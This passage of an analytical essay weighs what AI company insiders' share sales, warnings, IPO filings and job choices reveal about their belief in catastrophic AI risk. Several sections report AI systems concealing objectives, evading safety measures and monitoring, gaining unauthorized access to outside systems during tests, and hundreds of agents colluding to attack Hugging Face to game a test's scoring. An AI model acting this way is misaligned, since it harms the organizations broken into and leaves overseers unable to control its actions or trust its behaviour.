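The sum was also large enough that the remaining shares make almost no difference to how any of the founders lives. A founder who expected the world to end in ten years could spend $28 million a year, before tax, from this sale alone. Selling ten times as many shares would hardly have improved those years, so keeping them is weak evidence that the founder expects the world to last longer.

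Founders often hold on to shares to keep control of their company. That motive doesn't apply to Anthropic's founders, who jointly own a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many ordinary shares they sell.

Some commentators drew the opposite conclusion from the same sale. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, wrote that the founders seemed to have seen "the writing on the wall" for the company, though he conceded that their motives were impossible to determine. The timing doesn't support him, because the founders sold to the banks that ran the offering, at a price set before public trading began. They weren't reacting to the following week's fall in the share price.

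Staff below the founders also own large stakes. Cameron (2026) reports from the filings, in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, that they held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91 each, and more than 1.1 billion shares in other forms. At the offer price, these holdings were worth close to $250 billion. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the time, and an outside estimate put up to 2,800 of them above $10 million each.

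Most of this stock was under a lock-up. The filing allowed directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, to sell some shares from the first day of trading. The rules capped those sales at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The cap came to 315 million shares in the final prospectus, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Employees may sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. The founders can sell up to 29% of their shares about 180 days after the listing, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Other restricted shares become available in stages between December 15 and early February, with further releases over the following year.

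If Anthropic's staff have held on to their shares since November, that is therefore mostly because the lock-up stops them from selling. Nobody outside the company knows what they did with the 10% they were free to sell. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, but as MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) points out, the volume doesn't reveal how many of the sellers were insiders. Ordinary employees don't have to report their trades. Anthropic's eight officers and directors do, and by November 26 none had reported a sale on the open market. One director, Chris Liddell, had bought 60,240 shares at the offer price, for about $5 million. He had no need to buy any, so the purchase clearly shows confidence in the company. Researchers have studied at length whether such trades at other listed companies predict how those companies will do.

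### When fear is a reason to sell

Even if outsiders could see every trade, they would still need to know how a frightened insider would trade differently from a calm one. That depends on what the insider would do with the money.

Most people who sell a large block of shares reinvest the proceeds, often in a fund that owns a slice of the whole stock market. Let q be the chance of catastrophe in a given year, g the growth of the company's shares in a year without one, and r the growth of the fund. If a catastrophe would wipe out both, each dollar kept in the company has an expected value after a year of

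(1 − q) × (1 + g)

and each dollar moved to the fund has an expected value of

(1 − q) × (1 + r)

The factor (1 − q) appears in both and cancels, so the insider does better by holding whenever g is greater than r, whether q is zero or 50%. Two employees who both expect 20% growth from their employer and 7% from the fund have the same reason to hold, even if one is terrified of catastrophe and the other dismisses the risk.

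The cancellation fails for disasters that people survive. If an AI system caused terrible damage and governments responded by shutting the companies down, shares in those companies would probably fall much further than a broad fund. An employee who expected that should sell. An employee who expected a frightening near miss followed by strict regulation should also sell, but might be quite optimistic about humanity's chances, so a sale could reflect less fear of extinction rather than more.

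Fear matters more directly if the insider would spend the money. Spending a dollar today is certain, while a dollar of stock is useful next year only if there is a next year. If the insider cares equally about spending now and spending later, holding is better when

(1 − q) × (1 + g) > 1

Suppose someone owns $10 million of stock, expects it to grow by 20% in a year without a catastrophe, and puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 5%. The stock's expected value after a year is 10 × 1.2 × 0.95, or $11.4 million, so the owner still does better by waiting than by spending the money now. The risk works like a higher discount rate, the rate at which a person marks down money that arrives later. At 20% growth, spending everything now becomes the better choice only if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above about 17%. At 7% growth, the threshold would be about 6.5%.

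The table extends the example. Its last column assumes, as economists often prefer to, that doubling your spending brings the same gain in satisfaction however rich you are, instead of treating every dollar spent as equally valuable. Under that assumption, someone with no heirs and no other income should spend a fixed share of their wealth each year. That share is roughly their ordinary impatience, set here at 2%, plus the yearly chance of catastrophe.

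| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance within ten years | Expected value of $10 million of stock after one year | Expected value after ten years | Sensible spending in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $12.0 million | $61.9 million | $200,000 |
| 1% | 10% | $11.9 million | $56.0 million | $300,000 |
| 5% | 40% | $11.4 million | $37.1 million | $700,000 |
| 10% | 65% | $10.8 million | $21.6 million | $1.2 million |
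| 20% | 89% | $9.6 million | $6.6 million | $2.2 million |

Most of the fears insiders have voiced publicly are compatible with holding their shares. The top of Geoffrey Hinton's range, a 20% chance of catastrophe, comes to about 1.1% a year if spread evenly over 20 years, which barely changes the value of the shares. Even someone who saw a 50% chance of catastrophe within four years, or about 16% a year, would be close to indifferent between holding the shares and selling them to spend the money if they expected the shares to grow 20% a year.

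The last column is more useful to an outsider because it shows where fear should appear. An employee who thinks there is a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe should spend about three and a half times as much as one who thinks there is none. But to pay for this, the frightened employee needs to sell only 7% of their stock in the first year, compared with 2% for the calm one, so both would visibly keep well over 90%. Taxes, house purchases and the rules of a tender offer can easily change someone's sales by more than this five-point difference.

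An employee's decision to keep their shares should change an outsider's mind only slightly. Suppose that 90% of calm employees and 80% of frightened ones would keep most of their shares. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, so an outsider who had put the chance that this employee was frightened at 20% should lower it to about 18%. The outsider would still have to decide whether the employee's beliefs are evidence of the real danger.

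The argument has some force against extreme views. Someone who was sure everyone would be dead in two years, and who could sell, would have almost no reason to keep a fortune in stock for their own use. If nearly all insiders hold freely sellable shares and live modestly, that is decent evidence that few of them are that certain, though hardly any of the insiders who have warned the public claimed to be.

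### Other reasons to hold or sell

Several ordinary motives affect these decisions. The wish to diversify favors selling, while tax can favor either selling or holding. The longer a company stays private, the more its employees' options and share grants can leave them with tax bills they have no cash to pay, according to 金融界. Staff may sell shares just to cover those bills. Once they own the shares outright, tax becomes a reason to hold, because they can put off tax on any gain that hasn't already been taxed by not selling. For someone who paid $2.91 for a share that investors bought for $83 in the listing, nearly the whole price is gain.

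The founders' plans to give to charity make their shareholdings harder to interpret. The seven have said they intend to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic, though 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026) notes that the pledge is voluntary and that they can withdraw it. Donors in the United States can usually avoid tax on the gain by giving shares directly instead of selling them first. Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for later gifts to charity. If the founders keep their pledge, most of the shares they held in November will go to charity instead of funding their own spending.

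A large pledge probably shows that the donor thinks there may be a future in which to give, but not necessarily that the donor expects one. A donor who was worried about AI and wanted to fund safety research would also have a special reason to hold AI shares, because they would probably be worth the most if AI advanced very quickly, which is when the money would do the most good. A worried donor might therefore hold more AI shares than a calm one.

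Insiders' motives are even harder to infer because owning shares can discourage them from speaking about danger. An insider who holds stock and says nothing may not be worried, or may be trying to protect the share price.

### Reading expectations from interest rates

Economists have applied the same kind of inference to the market as a whole. In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued from long-term interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within the next few decades. They later developed the argument in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*.

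They start from the reasons people save. If you expect to be much richer in 20 years because AI has made the economy boom, you have less need to put money aside now, and you may want to borrow against your future income. If you expect to be dead in 20 years, saving is pointless. In either case people save less and borrow more, and lenders can charge more. A standard formula gives the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, as roughly

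r = ρ + q + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, q is the yearly chance of extinction, g is now the growth of people's spending, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and γ equal to 1, the real rate is 3% with no extinction risk and 8% with a risk of 5% a year. When the three economists first made their case, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid only about 1.5% a year above inflation.

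Interest rates have a big advantage over shareholdings as a test. An AI boom would tend to raise AI companies' profits while extinction would end them, so the two prospects push share prices in opposite directions, and prices could be high even if investors had considerable fear of extinction. Both prospects push interest rates up, so a low rate is evidence against both.

Critics replied that markets can't be relied on to price in extinction. An investor who foresees a catastrophe can bet that interest rates will rise, but the bet pays only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. Traders therefore have little incentive to correct a price that leaves out the risk of extinction, and the rate mostly reflects what the majority believes, including many people who have never thought about the question. Interest rates also respond to central banks, government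 debt and aging populations, which makes it hard to isolate a rise of a percentage point or two caused by fear of catastrophe.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term bond yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. If each release had convinced investors that a boom or a disaster was closer, yields should have risen. Investors may instead have concluded that extreme outcomes were less likely, or that growth would be slower, than they had thought.

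Even a perfectly efficient bond market would reveal little about insiders, because a few thousand employees own a tiny part of the world's wealth and their private fears would hardly affect the price of government debt. But the theory does imply that a frightened insider would shift more spending from the future to the present than a calm one would. An employee could do that by borrowing heavily against their shares without selling any, and their shareholdings would then look like those of someone confident about the future.

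In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet on the same principle with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Soares runs. Caplan, who doesn't expect AI to end the world, paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here on January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky has in effect borrowed the money for 13 years at a real interest rate of about 5.5%, and he expects never to have to repay it.

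## The dispute over whether insiders' public warnings rest on evidence

Many people who build frontier AI have warned of a catastrophe without quitting, and some of them run the companies. Their warnings should be easier to interpret than a share sale because the speakers can state their beliefs outright. Skeptics have offered two explanations that don't require AI to be dangerous. Some think the companies are advertising or seeking regulation that would suit them. Others accept that the speakers are sincere but think their fear comes from a creed common in the industry rather than from anything they have seen at work.

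### What serving insiders have said

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. The statement contains no probability, and someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% could have signed it sincerely, just as most people want governments to prevent nuclear war without expecting one soon.

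In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signers listed extinction among several possible harms, again without a probability, and asked companies not to punish staff who raise concerns. They also wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information about the capabilities and limitations of their systems". If so, insiders have evidence that outsiders lack, but the signers disclosed none of it, so outsiders had to take their word that it existed and was worrying.

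The largest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on July 28, 2026, signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. By September Nolan put the number above 1,300, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The signers asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The number of signatures doesn't show how many employees expect a catastrophe. An employee who puts the risk at 2% may want the ability to slow down as much as one who puts it at 50%, and so may one who worries mainly about cyberattacks. The signers also work together and read the same arguments, so their signatures represent far fewer than 1,100 independent judgments.

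Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, backed Jacob Coxon in September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

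Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI systems, wrote the same night in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff see more unreleased models and internal test results, so if those results are alarming, concern should rise with seniority. But senior staff also tend to have joined when Anthropic was small and attracted mostly people who were already worried, and they usually own more shares. To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask the same employees how concerned they were at several points as they rose through the company.

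OpenAI's leaders had given similar warnings a few days earlier, though without numbers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. He thought people could lose control of AI if they did nothing.

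According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. These remarks are compatible, since a 10% to 25% chance of disaster leaves a 75% to 90% chance of avoiding it, but quoting only one can make him sound more pessimistic or more optimistic than he is.

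### Warnings as marketing

Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations, and that they invite regulation that would benefit only them, as the dominant companies. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* also mentions claims of "marketing hype" before the companies' stock market listings. The argument is that investors will assume a system capable of ending the world can also do a lot of profitable work. Regulation could also help the companies, because they can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't.

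Most insiders who still work at the companies own shares, which gives them a financial motive to want people to believe in very powerful AI. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, added a reason to distrust the companies' appeals for regulation. He wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

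Bores's example makes the companies look insincere, but it also counts against the idea that they issue warnings to be regulated. A company that wanted costly rules to keep out smaller rivals would presumably welcome compulsory audits. The need for capital already keeps out most smaller rivals. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has made about $750 billion in computing commitments. Complying with safety rules would cost little by comparison.

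Frontier AI companies could more plausibly gain from restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run. These models compete with the paid services of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects that if someone deliberately used one to hack a company, governments would severely restrict the development of stronger ones. But it doesn't follow that the companies' researchers had this in mind when they wrote about extinction, and Lambert doesn't think they did. He believes that Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive and probably asked safety advocates to spread his post. Lambert considers both normal practice. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and rejects the theory that it was a political campaign or a scheme to win favorable regulation.

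What insiders say in private also counts against the view that their warnings are marketing. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear to colleagues. Axios reported that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. If insiders were advertising, they would be more alarming in public than in private. Outsiders can't check these confidential conversations, but in October 2026 Anthropic had to describe the danger in a public document.

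### What Anthropic told investors

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates an important fact or omits one they needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company can also be liable for stating an opinion it doesn't hold. Congress later protected many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering. The regulator does not vouch for the contents of these filings, as Anthropic had to state on the cover of its own.

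Anthropic warned investors in its filing that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponize them or give them a high degree of autonomy. According to Nolan, the company acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization". This acknowledgment is a statement of fact about what its people believe, so a court could compare it with internal messages.

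Anthropic also made the more specific admissions that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

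The length of the warnings is weaker evidence than headlines suggested. The risk section ran to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as the one Meta wrote for its listing, but lawyers have good reason to include too much, because shareholders who lose money tend to sue over dangers a company left out and rarely over ones it exaggerated. Leaving out extinction would also have been risky after Hubinger's post. The State of AI, a small website, pointed out before the filing that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, its head of alignment science would be publicly contradicting it. If the lawyers would have insisted on such a warning 80% of the time even if no executive believed it, and would certainly have included it if the executives did, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25.

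The filing's tone is more revealing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, read the document closely and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He wrote that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

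Hubinger's post and Anthropic's warning describe the same danger differently. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. The filing's warning about existential risk, quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, has no number or date and makes the danger depend on inadequate safeguards. Hubinger feared that nobody yet knows what adequate safeguards for superintelligence would be. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic mostly described consequences for its own business, such as regulation, damage to its reputation or a shortage of insurance. It warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about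 the risks to everyone else. But the purpose of a prospectus is to tell investors how they might lose money, and the law doesn't require it to cover harm to other people.

This contrast counts against the simplest version of the marketing reading. A prospectus is meant to sell shares. If talk of extinction made Anthropic's shares more attractive, its lawyers and bankers would both have wanted plenty of it, and the language should have been at least as strong as Hubinger's. Instead, the company used milder language with investors than its own researcher had used with the public, so it evidently did not think that giving a probability of human extinction would help sell shares.

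The claim that these warnings are marketing holds up in a more modest form. Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by emphasizing safety. Anthropic itself described building trustworthy AI as a shared responsibility and predicted that "the market will reward it", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). A company with that strategy benefits if customers believe that AI is dangerous and that this particular developer is careful, but not if its head of alignment science announces that it has no plan for superintelligence. Statements like Hubinger's are therefore the hardest to dismiss as advertising, while executives' general remarks about great risks and benefits are the easiest.

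### Warnings as a creed

Even if insiders mean what they say, they may be wrong for reasons they share. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, takes the Anthropic posts as sincere and finds them "deranged". He guesses that the companies' leaders and many of their staff hold what the writer Adam Becker calls an ideology of technological salvation. In this ideology, superintelligence is a digital deity that will either heal or destroy the world, and they are the prophets preparing for its arrival.

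Newport thinks the engineers are describing something much narrower than AI in general. He describes an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. The ones that caused trouble in the summer of 2026 had hacking tools, models without their usual guardrails, few or no limits on what they could do, and sometimes days to run unsupervised. He cites an OpenAI review that found no high-severity incidents in tens of millions of records from coding agents. He proposes that the companies stop building the dangerous kind, which he thinks would cost them almost no revenue.

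Lambert is more sympathetic to the people involved. He thinks Coxon acted in good faith and that a substantial group of employees at frontier AI companies, though perhaps not a majority, holds similar views. But he and his friends elsewhere in the field find that people at these companies, Anthropic especially, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their understanding of technical progress. He also attributes the distortion to the fact that many of these researchers bet on AI early and have been right "again and again", so they have learned to trust their own extrapolations. He doesn't think past success guarantees that the next forecast will be right.

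Some evidence fits the creed reading. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who visited Anthropic in 2023 and found that "dread was a dominant theme". That was three years before AI agents broke into other companies' systems, so those incidents can't have been the original cause of the staff's fear. Amodei also gave his range of 10% to 25% in 2023. If his estimate is still about the same after three years of rapid progress and several serious incidents, either events have gone roughly as he expected or they haven't influenced his estimate much.

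People outside frontier AI companies have also arrived at such figures. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan notes that these results are close to Hubinger's number. Hubinger's claim is much stronger, because he meant everyone dying within ten years, while the survey questions had no deadline and also covered outcomes that people would survive. Even so, if researchers with no access to frontier companies' secrets gave similar answers four years earlier, an insider's 10% is not in itself a sign of secret evidence.

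### What the speakers cite

Marks cited models from more than one developer that had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments and into real-world companies" without being asked to. Warnings based on a creed that had lost touch with reality would contain little about particular models. He also said that researchers have no reliable way to align such systems, only methods that nudge them toward better behavior.

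Outsiders have examined the best-known case, the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. One reader of Lambert's essay quoted the investigators' finding that the agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, which very rarely stopped them.

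Newport would reply that OpenAI had built exactly the sort of unstable system he describes. That is a fair point about this incident, but the worry remains because the companies are trying to build agents that work for long periods with little supervision, and such agents are more useful the less supervision they need. Lambert, who doesn't expect extinction either, was troubled instead that the agents had been misbehaving for months and that OpenAI sometimes took weeks to discover a hack.

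Insiders support some of their claims with events and others mainly with forecasts.

| Claim | What insiders cite | What skeptics answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models sometimes break the limits set for them | Break-ins at Hugging Face and other organizations during tests | Developers had removed guardrails and supplied hacking tools |
| Developers struggle to tell whether a model is safe | Models that recognize tests or conceal their objectives | The problem is hard but solvable, and companies should let more scientists study it |
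| AI will soon speed up its own development | Models already write most of the code and do a growing share of the research | People remain a bottleneck, and models' abilities are too uneven |
| A superintelligent system could kill everyone | Extrapolation from the other claims | Complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing |

Some measurements support the claim that AI is speeding up its own development. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic's own research institute reported in June 2026 that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code recently added to its software, and that a typical engineer was producing about eight times as much code each day as in 2024. Anthropic warned in its filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred" (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*). It added that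 flaws in one model could pass into the next and compound.

Lambert accepts that AI helps with research, but he expects what he calls lossy self-improvement, in which the gains are much smaller than insiders hope because models still lack intuition and creativity and organizations can only make decisions so fast. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. Measurement can settle how much faster research is going, and insiders have much better access to the data than Lambert or Newport does.

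No one has observed a superintelligent system, so estimates of extinction also depend on steps that no incident can test directly. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 25% chance that its developers will fail to control it, and a 50% chance that it would then kill everyone. Her estimate is

0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Ben accepts the same 25% but puts the other two figures at 2% and 10%, for an overall estimate of 0.05%. Both then read about the Hugging Face incident, and each raises the chance of losing control from 25% to 50%. Anna's estimate rises to 12.5% and Ben's to 0.1%. They responded to the evidence in the same way, but Anna's estimate is still 125 times Ben's because the incident had no bearing on most of their disagreement.

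The view that insiders' warnings express a creed is therefore wrong about the warnings that models misbehave and are becoming harder to monitor, since outsiders have also documented the incidents behind them. It is more plausible for Hubinger's 10% figure, which depends heavily on forecasts that a community can easily come to share, though insiders may have private reasons for those forecasts. Axios argued that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, but conceded that their vague warnings are impossible to check.

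### What the companies have given up

If executives believe what they and their staff say, those beliefs should affect what their companies do, at least when caution is expensive. Their actions have not always matched their words. In September 2026 Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. The Straits Times reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. That sounds low for a company whose chief executive sees at least a 10% chance of disaster, though safety research may lack good ideas and people rather than computing power.

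OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development after the Hugging Face break-in, but by August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A month later it shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

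Shelving a finished model costs money, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously, but it is weaker evidence about extinction risk. Customers don't want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and a company that had just caused an international incident had strong commercial and legal reasons to avoid another, so OpenAI could have withheld the model even if everyone there thought extinction was impossible. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

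Anthropic's clearest sacrifice for a principle before November came in a dispute over how governments use AI rather than whether developers can control it. The company refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. In late October Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself and wanted the rest of the industry to move together.

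A month later Anthropic did slow down a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. He also said Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause may cost Anthropic more than the pretraining delay, because the company had told investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue.

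Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its stock began trading, too late to affect the price of the offering, so the delay is hard to explain as a way of selling shares. It could still be a bid for favorable regulation, because Amodei proposed legislation in the same essay, and lawmakers are more likely to listen to a company that has already made a sacrifice. Suppose a company whose leaders are frightened has a 50% chance of making such an announcement in a given year, and one whose leaders are calm but want goodwill in Washington has a 25% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so an outsider who had thought Anthropic's leaders equally likely to be frightened or calm should now put the chance that they are frightened at about 67%.

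The six-week delay probably did little to reduce the danger itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI may develop, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. But such a small effect doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders are calm, because even a terrified executive would have little reason to stop alone for longer if it gained so little time, and good reason to ask for rules that bind every company.

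## The case that staying is compatible with believing the risk is high

A frightened executive has little reason to stop if other companies continue, and a single employee has even less. An executive can delay a model by six weeks, but when a researcher resigns, a colleague or a new recruit usually takes over the work. People who hold the fourth reading of insiders' behavior conclude from this that a job at a frontier AI company reveals very little about how large an employee thinks the risk is.

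In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes AI's leading figures as begging the world to make them brake while they press the accelerator "with every fiber of their being". He imagines a future species reading their letters and concluding that they were delusional for believing they had no choice but to build what they feared. An outsider who trusts actions over words might conclude that insiders aren't very afraid.

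### Why the level of risk can cancel

In the earlier formula, an employee resigned when p × L > W, where L was how heavily the employee would weigh having helped cause a catastrophe. That formula suits people who refuse to take part in anything too dangerous, whatever would happen without them. Other people care mainly about whether the catastrophe happens, so they compare what would happen if they stayed with what would happen if they left.

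Let p be the chance of catastrophe if the employee leaves and p + d the chance if the employee stays. The difference d is negative if the employee's work makes the world safer. V is how bad a catastrophe would be, and W is again everything else that staying is worth. Staying is better when

W − (p + d) × V > −p × V

The term p × V appears on both sides, which leaves

W > d × V

Suppose a safety researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20.000% if she stays and 20.001% if she leaves. By her estimate, staying lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. Among 8 billion people, that saves 80,000 lives on average, so she has an excellent reason to stay even without pay. If she put the two figures at 2.000% and 2.001%, she would expect to save the same number of lives and have the same reason to stay.

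Suppose an engineer's work raises the risk from 20.000% to 20.001%. If he cares about those 80,000 lives, he should quit, and he should also quit if the figures are 2.000% and 2.001%. If he cares only about his own survival, his job exposes him to an extra one-in-100,000 chance of death. Someone who would accept that chance for $100 should keep any job that pays at least $100 more than the alternative. Whether he should stay therefore depends on his pay and the sign of d, not on the overall level of risk.

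The cancellation isn't always complete, because d can depend on p. A researcher who expects to prevent a fixed fraction of catastrophes will do ten times as much good if the risk is 20% as if it is 2%. People who think the risk is high then have more reason to do safety work at a frontier AI company, so taking such a job is weak evidence that someone is worried.

In the earlier example of a company where one employee in 1,000 resigned, the 999 who stayed were reassuring only on the assumption that high risk would triple the resignation rate. But if frightened employees mostly reason as the safety researcher does, they resign about as rarely as calm ones, and an outsider learns almost nothing from counting those who stay.

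### The reasons insiders give

Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley culture, has interviewed researchers at frontier AI companies off the record. In June 2026 she told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone is "not an uncommon belief" among them. She added that if she believed this, and also expected AI to displace millions of jobs, she probably wouldn't build it.

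When Sun asked researchers why they did this work, the more common answer was that success would be wonderful, bringing an end to disease, much cheaper goods and freedom from demeaning work. Others thought that somebody was bound to build superintelligence: "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." They believed they could at least make a safer product than a rival would, and some wanted a financial stake in whatever came next. Qureshi, who interviewed Sun, notes that a few people in the field hope machines will eventually run the world in place of humans. A person with that hope may not consider human loss of control a disaster.

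How high a person can believe the risk is and still stay depends on which of these answers they give. Someone who accepts a 10% chance of extinction for the sake of a cure for every disease might refuse at 60%, so staying still implies an upper limit on their estimate, though a high one. Someone who thinks a rival would do the same work anyway could stay at any level of risk. Sun didn't say how many people she interviewed, and some were her friends, so her interviews are evidence that worried people do this work but not of how many do.

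Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, is a clearer case because he wrote publicly about the risk for years before he joined Anthropic. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, where he studied the dangers of advanced AI. In his November 2025 post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he announced that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the written principles behind it. In the same post, he gave the technology a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic would cause human extinction or play an important part in it. An outsider who inferred from his new job that he considered the risk small would have been wrong.

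Carlsmith's defense of his decision follows the logic of d quite closely. He imagined the AI industry with and without Anthropic and felt worse about the industry without it. A frontier AI company can study alarming behavior in the newest models, set an example for the industry and tell governments what it has found, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He was less sure than he would have liked that these benefits outweighed the company's contribution to the race. But he didn't think his decision depended on whether they did, since he could do good at a harmful company "provided that my working there, in particular, would be net good".

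He acknowledged that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their written principles, in which case better principles would help little. He also thought he might do more valuable work somewhere else. He was therefore much less confident in his estimate of his own effect than in his belief that the risk was high.

In July 2025, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic that year, told Robert Wiblin that humanity's handling of AI was probably close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 10. He still argues that it helps to have a careful company among the leaders. He thinks a competitive company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. It can also attract people who want to work somewhere responsible, which gives rivals a reason to improve.

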